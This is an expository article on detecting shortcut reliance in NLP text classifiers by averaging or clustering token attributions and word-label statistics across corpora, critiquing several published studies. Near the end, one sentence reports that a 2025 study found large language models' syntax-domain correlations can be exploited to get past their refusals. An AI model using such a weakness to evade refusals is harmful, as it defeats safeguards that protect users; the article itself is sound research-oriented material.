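# Averaging attributions over a corpus to find spurious reliance in language models

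## Spurious reliance and the statistics used to look for it

A text classifier is a model that assigns a label to a passage, for example "positive" or "negative" for a film review. It learns to do this from labelled examples, but it may not learn what its makers intended. Some reviews in IMDB, a set of 50,000 film reviews that many researchers use to train and test such models, include a score such as "3 out of 10". A model that has learned to read these scores can label those reviews correctly while ignoring the rest of the text. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) describes sentiment classifiers that largely do this. Such a model looks excellent on a test set from the same website, but its accuracy there isn't enough to predict how it will do on reviews without a score.

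If the task is to judge what the reviewer wrote about the film, the link between score and label is a spurious correlation, which is an association between a property of the input and the label that the task does not justify. When a trained model uses such a correlation, this is called spurious reliance, or using a shortcut. An artefact is a spurious correlation created by the way a dataset was collected or annotated.

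Accuracy figures do not show whether a model relies on shortcuts, and nobody can read 50,000 reviews looking for cues they have not thought of. An attribution method can help by scoring how much each part of an input, usually a token (a word or piece of a word), contributed to the model's output. Averaging or clustering these scores over thousands of texts produces an aggregate attribution, such as a ranking of the tokens that contribute most across the corpus. If "10" ranks near the top, beside "awful" and "excellent", the model may be relying on a shortcut.

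### What it can mean to say that a model uses a word

Someone who suspects the token "3" in reviews of this sort might be making any of three claims, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for another.

They might mean a correlation in the dataset, where most reviews that contain "3 out of 10" are labeled negative. This is a property of the data, so we can check it by counting reviews, without training a model.

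They might mean that an attribution method assigns "3" a high score for a given model and a given review. That score describes the model only indirectly, because it also depends on choices built into the method's formula. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of these methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out that most of them, including all gradient-based ones, measure associations relative to a reference point. These associations amount to causal effects only under assumptions about how the data arose, and authors rarely state those assumptions.

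Reliance can also mean an effect, where changing the "3" to an "8" and leaving everything else alone changes the model's output. In *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020) wrote a program that searches for a small edit that flips a classifier's prediction. Their classifier used RoBERTa-large, a pretrained language model. In one positive review, the program changed "7/10" to "4/10", and the prediction went from positive to negative even though the prose was still full of praise. Word counts and attribution scores could not have established this effect, but the result covers only one review.

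*Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) divides tests that edit the input into two kinds. An invariance test changes something that should not affect the label, so a good model's prediction should stay the same. A sensitivity test makes roughly the smallest change that flips the true label, so the prediction should flip too. It isn't obvious which kind of test editing a film's score is. For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019), Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton paid crowd workers to rewrite IMDB reviews so that the opposite label applied, with no unnecessary changes. Some workers changed the rating, for example from "3 stars out of 10" to "8 stars out of 10", alongside words such as "worst", which became "wildest". So ordinary readers treat the score as part of what makes a review positive. Whether to call it spurious depends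 on what the task is for, which can't be determined from the data.

### Four statistics that need no model

The correlation claim is the cheapest to check. Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, is the logarithm of how much more often a word *w* and a label *l* occur together than they would by chance:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(w,l)=\log\frac{p(w,l)}{p(w)\,p(l)}=\log\frac{p(l\mid w)}{p(l)}$$

It is zero when word and label are independent. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit.

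Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, applied PMI to SNLI, a dataset for natural language inference. Each example has a premise, a hypothesis, and a label for whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses to fit given labels, and negating a sentence is an easy way to contradict it, so "nobody" and "no" became strong signs of contradiction. A simple classifier given only the hypotheses labelled 67% of them correctly, compared with 34% for always guessing the most common label.

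Local mutual information, or LMI, multiplies PMI by the joint frequency of word and label, so that a common pairing counts for more:

$$\mathrm{LMI}(w,l)=p(w,l)\,\log\frac{p(l\mid w)}{p(l)}$$

Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, applied local mutual information (LMI) to FEVER, a dataset of claims for models to check against evidence. The word pair "did not" had the highest LMI for the label "refutes", and 83% of its occurrences in the training claims carried that label, whatever the evidence said.

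The odds ratio compares the odds of a label when a feature is present with the odds when it is absent. If *a* texts with the word have the label and *b* do not, and *c* texts without the word have the label and *d* do not, the ratio is

$$\mathrm{OR}=\frac{a/b}{c/d}$$

and a value of 1 means no association. It is still in current use. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, report an odds ratio of 2.86 between "never" and contradiction in MNLI, a successor to SNLI with more varied text.

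The z-statistic comes from Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*. It measures how far the observed share of a label among a word's *n* occurrences, written $\hat p$, lies from the share $p_0$ that an unbiased dataset would show, in units of the standard error:

$$z=\frac{\hat p-p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}$$

For a balanced dataset with two labels $p_0$ is 1/2, and for SNLI, with three, it is 1/3.

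In an imaginary corpus of 10,000 film reviews, half of them positive, a word occurs in 400 reviews, of which 240 are positive. The positive share is 0.6 and the standard error is $\sqrt{0.25/400}=0.025$, so z = 0.1/0.025 = 4. PMI is log₂(0.6/0.5), about 0.26 bits. LMI is PMI times 0.024, the share of all reviews that are positive and contain the word, or 0.0063 bits. The odds of a positive review are 240 to 160 with the word and 4,760 to 4,840 without it, so the odds ratio is 1.53. The table compares this word with a very rare one and a very common one from the same corpus.

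| Word | Texts with it | Positive among them | PMI (bits) | LMI (bits) | Odds ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 4 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.0004 | infinite | 2.0 |
| Middling | 400 | 240 | 0.26 | 0.0063 | 1.53 | 4.0 |
| Common | 5,000 | 2,600 | 0.06 | 0.0147 | 1.17 | 2.8 |

PMI and the odds ratio rank the rare word first, LMI ranks the common word first, and z ranks the middling word first. The rare word's four positive reviews out of four are weak evidence, since a fair coin lands heads four times in a row one time in sixteen, but PMI has no term for how often a word occurs. Gardner and colleagues' main complaint is that, as a result, a strict PMI ranking fills up with words that appear once, and people then apply arbitrary cutoffs. Gururangan and colleagues had earlier addressed the problem by adding 100 to every count. That would change the rare word's four out of four to 104 out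 of 204 and reduce its PMI to about 0.03 bits, compared with 0.18 for the middling word.

LMI errs in the other direction, by favoring frequent word pairs even when their association with a label is weak. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, Román Jaimes (2025) ranked SNLI's word pairs by their LMI with contradiction. "In the" ranked first, although only 42% of the examples containing it are contradictions, compared with 33% by chance. "Nobody is" ranked sixth, although examples containing it are always contradictions. Replacing the joint frequency in LMI with its logarithm moved "nobody is" to first place.

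The odds ratio can be corrected in a similar way. *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model* (2026) uses a 2008 version by Monroe and colleagues, which adds a small constant to each count, takes the logarithm of the ratio and divides by the standard deviation. The constant prevents infinite ratios, and the division moves rare words down the list.

A z of 4 would be convincing for a single word chosen in advance, since chance alone produces one that high about three times in 100,000. But researchers test the whole vocabulary, which in SNLI is 28,000 words, and in that many tests chance should produce roughly one z of 4 or more. Gardner and colleagues therefore used a Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate, here 0.01, by the number of tests. This raises the threshold to a z of about 5, so the word in the example would have needed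 250 positive reviews instead of 240. A great many SNLI words still passed, far more than a PMI ranking suggests. Ravuru and Srivastava used a milder correction, which limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported findings that are false. They also require each association to appear again in a separate part of the data.

Gardner and colleagues count every occurrence of a word, so a review that repeats "boring" five times adds five to *n*. Those five occurrences share one label and are not independent observations, which makes z too large. This matters more for film reviews than for SNLI's short sentences. The worked example counts texts instead, which is safer for long documents.

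### Why a correlation may be neither spurious nor used

None of these statistics distinguishes "awful" from "3 out of 10". Gardner and colleagues argue that this distinction is unnecessary, because in a language-understanding task every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious. They define a competency problem as one in which no single feature alone carries information about the label, so that $p(y\mid x_i)$ is uniform for every feature $x_i$. For example, most film reviews containing "amazing" are positive, but negation, sarcasm or metaphor can reverse the word's meaning, so a competent reader would not decide on that word alone. On this view, the correlation reflects how people happen to write film reviews. They grant that a system meant only to classify film reviews accurately should exploit it.

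They add a small model of how such correlations get into data. Somebody draws texts from an unbiased source and, whenever the word appears in a negative one, throws it back with probability *r*. The share of positive labels among texts with the word is then

$$p(y\mid x_i)=\frac{1}{2-r}$$

A share of 0.6, as in the worked example, corresponds to discarding one negative text in three. Collecting more data by the same procedure leaves the share at 0.6, but z grows with the square root of *n*, so a corpus a hundred times larger would give the same word a z of 40. Large datasets therefore show more statistically significant artefacts than small ones, even when their writers were no more biased.

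Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, tests this position on a toy language. Every sentence consists of a food, a link ("is", "isn't" or a longer equivalent) and an adjective. The sentiment label depends only on the link and the adjective. If the writers like pizza and dislike sushi, pizza appears with praise a little more often than chance, by an amount α. The share of pizza sentences that are positive is then (1+α)/2, so α = 0.2 gives the 0.6 of the worked example. "Pizza" correlates with the label, but swapping it for "sushi" never changes the correct label. The correlation is therefore spurious in the causal sense, and it will mislead a model when the reviewers have other tastes.

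In the same toy language, a label can depend on a word that has no correlation with it. If "is" and "isn't" are equally common in positive and negative sentences, then "delicious" appears as often in "isn't delicious" as in "is delicious", and neither "delicious" nor "isn't" correlates with the label. Their PMI with the label is zero, yet replacing "is" with "isn't" reverses the sentiment of any sentence in the language. Eisenstein stresses that this perfect balance is very unlikely in real text. Nearly every word will therefore correlate with some label, and identifying the correlations that could mislead a model takes knowledge of the task. Some spurious features, like the word "pizza", have no effect on the true label. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) points out that the true label does depend on others, and suggests that these are more common in language tasks.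 A model should use these features but not rely on them alone.

Eisenstein's position is more useful for finding shortcuts. Under the strict definition, nearly every word in a dataset is spurious, including "awful", so a list of spurious words doesn't help in deciding what to fix.

A model may not use a correlation that is present in its training data. Ravuru and Srivastava give a good example from MNLI, where a premise with "always" or "every" together with a hypothesis with "never" or "no" has an odds ratio of 10.01 with contradiction, more than three times that of "never" alone. They had a language model rewrite such examples to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label. The rewrites did not reliably lower the probability of contradiction in either of the two classifiers they tested, BERT and RoBERTa. Of ten patterns that had passed their statistical tests, BERT depended on nine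 and RoBERTa on six, although both were trained on the same data.

In the sentiment results, words with odds ratios averaging about 5 in IMDB and in SST-2, a set of single sentences from film reviews, all failed the same editing test. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this, since sentiment words are what the task measures. But a rewrite that removes "awful" and keeps the review negative has to express the same judgment in other words, and a model that handles both phrasings correctly will make the same prediction. So the test does not show that the classifier ignores "awful". The result also comes from one model and one training run.

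Weak correlations, however, can affect a model's predictions. Gardner and colleagues gave one-word inputs to a classifier trained on SNLI. They compared the 50 words with the highest z for each label with the 50 lowest. The average probability the classifier gave the label differed between the two groups by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. The high-z words included even bland ones such as "for" and "there". A word may have less effect in a full sentence than it does alone.

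### Scores for single tokens

A linear classifier multiplies each word's count by a coefficient and adds up the results, so its coefficients show which words it relies on. *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* (2020) reports a sentiment classifier with a larger coefficient on "seagal", the surname of a martial-arts actor, than on "failure". A neural network doesn't have one fixed coefficient per word. The nearest equivalent is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as the input changes.

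A language model turns each token into an embedding, a vector of numbers $x_i$. Write $f_c(x)$ for the model's output for class *c*, either a probability or the raw score behind it. The gradient of $f_c$ with respect to $x_i$ is then also a vector, and a method has to reduce it to one number per token. The gradient norm takes its length, and gradient times input takes its dot product with the embedding:

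$$s_i=\lVert\nabla_{x_i}f_c(x)\rVert \qquad\text{and}\qquad s_i=\nabla_{x_i}f_c(x)\cdot x_i$$

Both scores depend only on the slope at the input itself, which may be zero. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so both scores are zero, even though moving the input from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1. Similarly, the slope can be close to zero when a classifier already gives its answer a probability near 1.

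Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the slopes along a straight line from a baseline input *b*, an uninformative input that stands for the absence of evidence, to the actual input:

$$s_i=(x_i-b_i)\cdot\int_0^1\nabla_{x_i}f_c\big(b+t\,(x-b)\big)\,dt$$

In the example, the slope is 1 for half the distance and 0 for the rest. Multiplying the average slope of 1/2 by the distance of 2 gives the correct score of 1. The scores of all tokens add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline, a property called completeness. For text, the baseline may be a vector of zeros or the embedding of the special token that marks a masked or unknown word. No baseline is neutral. Bastings and colleagues found that the scores for BERT depended heavily on the baseline, and Sarpong and Commey want every study to report the one it used.

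LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, needs no gradients and works with any classifier. It makes many copies of a text with random words missing or masked, runs the model on each and gives more weight to the copies closest to the original. It then fits a linear model that predicts the output from which words are present, and the coefficients are the scores. In one trial the classifier sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy, and LIME gave high scores to "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training texts, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. Here the correlation and the attribution point the same way. (SHAP, a relative of LIME, averages a token's contribution over many combinations of the other tokens.)

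Attention weights are the numbers a transformer, the usual design of language models, uses to mix in information from other tokens when it processes a given one. They are convenient as a measure of importance, since the model already computes them, but Bastings and colleagues leave them out of their comparison because earlier work had found them weak predictors of what a model does.

When $f_c$ is the output for "positive", a signed score above zero means that the token pushed the model towards "positive", and a score below zero means that it pushed the model away. The "3" in "3 out of 10" should therefore get a negative score. An unsigned score, such as the gradient norm, has only a size, so "3" and "9" could get the same value. The sign also depends on the choice of class. If $f_c$ is the output for whichever label the model predicted, the "3" in a review the model classifies as "negative"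 gets a positive score.

The choice of attribution method can move a token from first to last in a ranking. In a film-review sentence from Bastings and colleagues, the token "eastwood" ranks first by gradient norm, last by gradient times input and by LIME, and in the middle by integrated gradients. A token that counts strongly against the prediction would produce much of that pattern, but a developer who looked at only one of the four rankings would not know that.

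For a single review the cost of all this hardly matters. For a corpus of 100,000 texts it does.

| Method | Score | Runs of the model for 100,000 texts |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | unsigned | 100,000 forward |
| Gradient norm | unsigned | 100,000 forward and backward |
| Gradient times input | signed | 100,000 forward and backward |
| Integrated gradients, 100 steps | signed | 10 million forward and backward |
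| LIME, 3,000 copies per text | signed | 300 million forward |

On a machine that does 1,000 runs a second, the gradient methods would finish in under two minutes, integrated gradients in just under three hours and LIME in three and a half days. This comparison is somewhat unfair to LIME, because its runs are forward only, while the other methods also need a backward pass. The larger settings may not be worth the extra computation. Bastings and colleagues found little gain from raising integrated gradients from 100 steps to 1,000. LIME improved between 100 and 1,000 copies, particularly on long texts, but hardly at all between 1,000 and 3,000, so 100 million runs would do nearly as well as 300 million.

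Editing also takes little compute if somebody already knows which word to change, since each edited text needs only one more run. Searching for the edit takes much longer. Ross and colleagues' program needed about 15 seconds per IMDB review, which would come to more than 17 days for 100,000 reviews.

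## What averaged attributions have found in real corpora

Researchers have averaged or clustered attributions over film reviews, product reviews, Wikipedia comments, web pages and parliamentary speeches. Nearly all of them studied classifiers built on BERT or a model of similar size, which are far smaller than current generative models. They found some shortcuts that nobody had specified in advance, but also long lists of words that may or may not be shortcuts, and deciding which words are shortcuts has proved harder than computing the averages.

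### Ranking words by their average score

The simplest design is to rank the vocabulary by average score and then try to remove the words that ought to matter. *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) did this in three steps with BERT classifiers.

The first step takes its scores from attention. BERT places a special token at the start of every text, and the classifier bases its prediction on that token's final vector. Wang and colleagues record how much attention weight each word has in computing this vector. They multiply the weight by the probability of the predicted label, and put a minus sign in front if the prediction is "negative". Averaging over the corpus gives a mean $\bar a_t$ for each token *t*, which they convert into an importance score:

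$$I_t=\frac{\bar a_t}{\sum_{v}\bar a_v},\qquad \hat I_t=\log I_t-\frac{\lambda}{\log(1+c_t)}$$

Here $c_t$ is the number of times the token occurs, and λ sets the strength of a penalty on rare tokens. Without the penalty, a token that occurs two or three times can rank at the top by chance, as it can in a PMI ranking. With natural logarithms, a token seen 10 times needs a mean about 3 times as high as a token seen 1,000 times to rank equally when λ = 4, and about 15 times as high when λ = 10.

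There is no obviously right value of λ. When it rises from 4 to 10, only 28 of the top 50 tokens remain, an overlap of .56. Wang and colleagues conclude that their method is not very sensitive to λ, but this seems generous, since somebody who reads the top 50 to decide what to fix would see 22 different words. The lists for λ = 8 and λ = 10 overlap by .92, but this is weaker evidence of stability than it seems. As λ grows, the penalty outweighs the attention scores and tokens end up ranked by frequency, so the lists are bound to converge.

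The formula also takes the logarithm of a signed mean, which is undefined when the mean is negative, as it is for words that occur mostly in texts the model classifies as negative. The published top words are almost all favourable, such as "terrific", "impeccable" and "irresistible" for SST-2, and "Awesome", "Excellent" and "Great" for Yelp reviews. So the ranking probably missed many shortcuts to the negative label, as well as words whose positive and negative scores cancel out.

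Most of the words on such a list are relevant to the task, so the second step tries to remove them by running the same model on another dataset for the same task. Wang and colleagues rescale the importance scores on each dataset to lie between 0 and 1, subtract one set from the other, and rank the tokens by the difference. "Great" should matter in both datasets and so fall in the ranking, while "Spielberg" should matter only in film reviews. They compared SST-2 with Yelp, and Amazon's kitchen reviews with its electronics reviews.

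In the third step, they replace each remaining candidate with synonyms from word vectors and two lexical databases, and discard the candidate if the model's accuracy hardly changes. In one complaint about a container that let bread go stale, changing "bread" to "loaf" turned the prediction from negative to positive.

Three crowd workers then judged each word. The table gives precision at 50 after each step, which is the share of the top 50 tokens that counted as shortcuts.

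| Dataset | Ranking only | After comparing datasets | After replacing synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | .02 | .04 | .32 |
| Yelp | .18 | .30 | .56 |
| Amazon Kitchen | .78 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Precision never falls from one step to the next, but it is unclear how much we can learn about the models from these figures. The workers saw a few sentences containing the word and answered yes or no when asked whether it determines the sentiment. Presumably "no" counted as "shortcut", in which case any word that expresses no opinion would count, whether or not the model uses it. The kitchen list includes "utensils", "Cuisinart", "Pyrex" and "dehumidifier", and 50 brand names copied from a catalogue would also have scored 1.00. The workers agreed fairly well about what the words mean, with an intraclass correlation of .72, but that agreement isn't evidence that the model uses them as shortcuts.

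Results with a different attribution method suggest the same conclusion. When integrated gradients replaced attention, precision at 50 rose only from .32 to .34 on SST-2 and from .56 to .60 on Yelp. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign of flexibility. But attribution methods often disagree sharply about the same model, so a metric that barely changes with the method may not measure how well the scores describe the model.

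The synonym step does provide evidence about the model, but it can miss real shortcuts and flag false ones. If a classifier has learned to treat every word for bread as a bad sign, replacing "bread" with "loaf" won't change the prediction, so the step will miss the shortcut. Conversely, "keep loaf I made fresh" is not good English, so the prediction may have changed because the sentence became odd.

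A more basic weakness of comparing datasets is the assumption that a shortcut is unimportant in the second dataset. This is reasonable for a film director's name but less so for ratings, since people also write "5 stars" about restaurants and kitchen products, and a cue with high scores in both datasets disappears in the subtraction. Kitchen and electronics reviews come from the same website, so they will share any artefacts it produces. Genuine words can also remain among the suspected shortcuts, such as "delicious", which matters for restaurants but rarely appears in film reviews. Wang and colleagues added the synonym step to deal with such words.

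Their best evidence comes from a classifier that had to tell surgeons from other physicians by their biographies, a task where the shortcut was known beforehand. The researchers who made the dataset had kept only one in ten of the female surgeons and male physicians, so that gendered words would predict the label, and had listed the words a good model should ignore. Six of the top ten tokens were on that list ("ms.", "mrs.", "she", "her", "he" and "his"), and 9 of the 12 listed words were in the top 50. So the ranking can reveal a blatant shortcut without a list of suspect words. But with a correlation this strong, a simple word count would probably also have put gendered words near the top.

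*Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* (Chew, Lin and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that doesn't need a second dataset. It compares the words whose embeddings are closest to a given word's before and after fine-tuning (the further training that turns a pretrained language model into a classifier). Before fine-tuning on SST-2, the neighbours of "spielberg" included "spiegel" and "rosenberg". Afterwards they included "exquisite" and "remarkable", probably because 92% of the training sentences with his name were positive. A word's score is the average change in predicted probability between its 100 old neighbours and its 100 new ones.

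On SST-2, annotators accepted 53% of the top 50 words as spurious, compared with 32% for Wang and colleagues. The comparison is loose because different people judged the words. The accepted words include "not" and "problem", which a competent reader would surely take into account when reading a review.

### How much of a ranking survives retraining

Wang and colleagues' penalty guards against noise from rare words. Retraining the same model can also change the ranking, and Rönnqvist, Myntti and colleagues (2021) measured this change in *Explaining Classes through Word Attributions*. They wanted keywords for eight registers of web text, such as narrative, opinion and how-to pages. They fine-tuned XLM-R, a multilingual model, 100 times, each time on a random two-thirds of 38,760 texts. In each run they applied integrated gradients to the remaining third, kept the 20 highest-scoring words of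 every correctly classified text, and averaged each word's scores. They then discarded words that were selected in fewer than about 60 of the 100 runs.

*Explaining Classes through Stable Word Attributions* (Rönnqvist, Myntti and colleagues, 2022), a fuller account by the same group, describes what this filter removes. Before filtering, the top ten words for the informational description class included "lollies", "verdant" and "forebears". Nine of the ten were selected in only one run, and the tenth, "colin", in three. The researchers had to go down to rank 22,940 on average to collect 100 stable keywords per class.

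Part of this is due to rarity, since a word that occurs in only one document lands in the held-out third in about 33 of 100 runs and can never pass the filter. But even the stable keywords from XLM-R appeared in 74% of runs on average, compared with 92% for those from a linear classifier trained on the same splits. If words are ranked by a single trained model's scores, some of the top words will probably be accidents of that training run.

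A stable word can still be a spurious cue. The 2021 account describes the discarded words as likely spurious in the sense of noise, but a spurious correlation that runs through the whole corpus remains after every reshuffle. "Reuters", "afp" and "newswire" were among the top keywords for narrative in all 100 runs, and "kardashians" in 76. The name of a news agency identifies the source of a text and has little to do with whether the text tells a story, so a classifier that relies on it could do badly on stories from other sources.

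Averages also differ in how they treat common words. Saynova, Bruinsma and colleagues (2023), in *Class Explanations*, trained a Swedish BERT to tell speeches by Social Democrats from speeches by Moderates, the two main parties in the Swedish parliament. They divided the sum of each word's LIME scores by the number of times the word occurs. For the Moderates, this ranks the Swedish words for "left-wing government" and "benefits dependency" near the top and the words for "as" and "one" at the bottom. SP-LIME, an older procedure that does not divide by occurrences, selects speeches whose explanations are full of "is", "the" and "we".

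Saynova and colleagues prefer content words because a political scientist can interpret them, but this preference risks missing shortcuts. Their classifier was right about 80% of the time, while two people who tried a sample of 100 speeches got 58% and 56% right. Some of the classifier's advantage may well come from habits of speech that show up in function words.

Their ranking did expose a leak in the data. The researchers had blanked out party names because the names would have made the task trivial, but the second- and third-ranked words for the Social Democrats were "moderate-led" and "kd", the abbreviation of a third party, the Christian Democrats.

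### Grouping texts by their highest-scoring words

A ranking treats each token separately, but a rating such as "3 / 10" spans several tokens. Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova (2023), in *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience*, therefore group whole texts by their highest-scoring tokens. They score tokens with the gradient norm, which had worked well for BERT in earlier tests.

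Each text becomes a vector with one entry for every token in the model's vocabulary. The entry is the largest score the token receives anywhere in the text, or zero if the token is absent. Ebert and colleagues keep the five largest entries and set the rest to zero. They scale the vector to length 1, because raw scores from different texts are not comparable. A standard algorithm called k-means then divides the texts into a chosen number of clusters, so that each text is close to the centre of its own cluster.

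In an imaginary review, "3" scores 0.6, "/" and "10" score 0.5 each, "bad" scores 0.3 and "plot" scores 0.2. A second review has the same five scores, in order, for "4", "/", "10", "dull" and "script", and a third has them for "awful", "waste", "avoid", "bad" and "acting". After scaling to unit length, the first review is 1.0 away from the second and 1.35 away from the third, where 1.41 is the distance between texts with no top token in common. The two reviews with ratings will therefore tend to be grouped together, although their digits and complaints differ.

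Ebert and colleagues first checked the procedure on a version of SST-2 with a planted shortcut, a pair of made-up words that determined the label regardless of the rest of the sentence. BERT learned this rule perfectly. Among the test sentences it classified as negative, 227 contained the pair, and one of three clusters held all 227 and nothing else. Clustering the texts by the classifier's final vector worked equally well. With vectors built from each word's PMI with the predicted label, one cluster held 226 of the 227 sentences, but they made up only 22% of that cluster.

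They then divided 2,500 IMDB reviews, all labelled negative by a BERT classifier, into five clusters. In four clusters, the top words were words like "terrible", "worst" and "boring". In the fifth, which held 5% of the reviews, they were "10", "4", "3", "/" and "2". A search for phrases such as "3 out of 10" found ratings in 245 of the 2,500 reviews, and in at least 12% of IMDB as a whole. The table compares the clusters with the search results. Precision is the share of a cluster's reviews that contain a rating, and recall is the share of all reviews with ratings that the cluster contains. Each row describes the cluster with the highest precision.

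| What represents each review | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm, top five tokens | .98 | .50 |
| Integrated gradients, top five tokens | .13 | .16 |
| PMI of each word with the predicted label | .12 | .19 |
| Average of the word embeddings | .16 | .13 |
| The classifier's final vector | .12 | .58 |

About 10% of these reviews contain a rating, so a random cluster would have a precision of about .10. Only the gradient norm does much better. Integrated gradients fails even though it is a respected method and was applied to the same model and reviews, so a developer who had chosen it would have seen no sign of the ratings. The number of clusters also matters for some rows. With 20 clusters instead of five, the classifier's final vector produced a small cluster with a precision of .94 and a recall of .21, while the result for the gradient norm hardly changed.

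According to Ebert and colleagues, PMI fails here because a token such as "3" occurs in both positive and negative reviews. This limitation comes from counting single tokens. The phrase "3 out of 10" must be rare in positive reviews, so counting phrases would probably have found it. Kaushik and colleagues and Ross and colleagues had already noticed the ratings by reading and editing reviews. With the clusters, however, somebody who had never thought of ratings could have found them by reading five short lists of words.

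The recall of .50 is harder to interpret. Most of the reviews the cluster missed had at most one digit among their top five tokens. Clustering the scores cannot show whether the model relied on the prose in those reviews or used the rating in a way the gradient norm did not capture.

A map of 10,000 Wikipedia comments, from a dataset labelled toxic or non-toxic, places comments with similar vectors close together. In one dense group, every comment began "redirect talk:" followed by a page title. Software had generated these comments, which made up about 1% of the data. The model correctly classifies them as non-toxic, but it learns nothing about toxic language from them, and they slightly inflate its test accuracy.

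Neither word stood out by PMI. About 90% of the comments are non-toxic, so even a word that never occurs in a toxic comment has a PMI of only log₂(1/0.9), or about 0.15 bits, with the non-toxic label. PMI is therefore poor at detecting shortcuts to a label this common.

The same technique can show how a classifier treats a single word in different contexts. Toxicity classifiers often react to "gay" even in harmless sentences, and this one gave a toxicity probability of .85 to a comment that objected to disrespect towards gay people. Among the 487 test comments containing the word, Ebert and colleagues found clusters of non-toxic ones in which "homosexual", "sexuality" or "LGBT" also scored highly. They conclude that harmless examples added to the training data should use other contexts, since the model already handles these.

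The vectors can also help to explain a single mistake. Ebert and colleagues read 200 misclassified comments and found 28 where the text gave no hint of why the model had erred. For each, they retrieved the five most similar training comments with the label the model had wrongly predicted. For example, the model called "fine with me . ck" toxic, and the neighbours of this comment contained swear words that people had broken up with dots and symbols to get past filters, leaving "ck" as a separate token. Ebert and colleagues found a possible reason in the neighbours for 22 of the 28 mistakes, compared with only 6 when they used the classifier's final vector. The PMI vectors, which were useless for the ratings, did about as well here, with 20. Ebert and colleagues grant that these judgments are subjective and that the gap between 22 and 20 may mean nothing.

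These vectors record which tokens scored highly but not their positions, so they cannot reveal a shortcut that depends on word order, text length or a token's position. They also can't show that a model ignores the premise in an inference task and uses only the hypothesis. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) reports that current large language models rely on correlations between a sentence's syntax and its subject area, and that this reliance can be exploited to get past their refusals. A list of high-scoring words would reveal little of this reliance.

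### Comparing attributions with word counts

If models pick up the correlations in their training data, the words with the highest attributions should often be the words most strongly associated with a label. Du, Manjunatha and colleagues (2021) tested this on MNLI and FEVER in *Towards Interpreting and Mitigating Shortcut Learning Behavior of NLU Models*. For each label, they marked the 5% of words with the highest local mutual information. They then computed integrated gradients for every training example and checked whether the words with the highest attributions were among those marked.

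| Dataset | Highest-scoring word is marked | At least one of the top two | At least one of the top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 25.3% | 51.3% | 66.0% |
| FEVER | 10.8% | 26.9% | 31.4% |

Du and colleagues conclude that the models rely heavily on these words. The figures are weak support for this, because there is no chance level to compare them with. Local mutual information favours frequent words, so the marked 5% consists largely of stop words (very common words such as "the" and "is"), punctuation, numbers and negations, which together make up a large part of any English text. If a quarter of the tokens in an average MNLI example were marked, a word picked at random would be marked as often as the highest-scoring one.

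The table gives some reason to doubt that the model relied more on marked words than on others. If it did, marked words should appear most often in first place. But in the 74.7% of MNLI examples where the highest-scoring word was not marked, the second-highest was marked 35% of the time, while the highest-scoring word was marked in 25.3% of all examples. The corresponding figures for FEVER were 18% and 10.8%.

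Du and colleagues placed an extra network on top of BERT and computed integrated gradients only through that network. The score for "not" therefore applies to BERT's output vector at that word's position, which also contains information from the surrounding words.

Their second finding is more convincing. In MNLI, the highest-scoring word was in the hypothesis for 75.8% of entailments, 94.6% of contradictions and 96.3% of neutral pairs. In FEVER, it was in the claim rather than the evidence for 83.8% to 99.9% of examples, depending on the label. MNLI premises are usually longer than hypotheses, so a word picked at random would be in the hypothesis less than half the time. The finding also fits Gururangan and colleagues' result that a classifier can do well on such data using only the hypothesis.

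Research on images has done more to rule out chance. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) divides images into blocks, ranks the blocks by attribution across a whole dataset, and uses permutation tests to check whether different models' rankings differ by more than chance. According to the paper, an earlier method that clustered attribution maps of images, much as Ebert and colleagues cluster texts, had no such test. A similar test for text would help to interpret figures like 25.3%.

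### Using the findings to change a model

If a list of suspected shortcuts is right, removing them should improve the model on data where they don't hold. Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020) give the clearest case in *FIND*. They trained small convolutional networks, an older design that detects short runs of words, to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. The final layer of each network classifies posts using 30 hidden features, which are numbers computed from the text. For each feature, they used layer-wise relevance propagation, an attribution method, to find the phrases in the training data that activated it most, and displayed those phrases as a word cloud.

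Crowd workers decided which class each word cloud suited. Many of the prominent words for atheism were names of people, such as "Keith" and "Schneider". The researchers disabled the features where the majority disagreed with the network, about 14 of the 30 on average, and retrained the final layer. The F1 score, which balances precision and recall, fell from .853 to .828 on newsgroup posts but rose from .731 to .799 on a separate collection of web pages about the two subjects. This is what one would expect if the disabled features had been shortcuts that worked only in the newsgroups.

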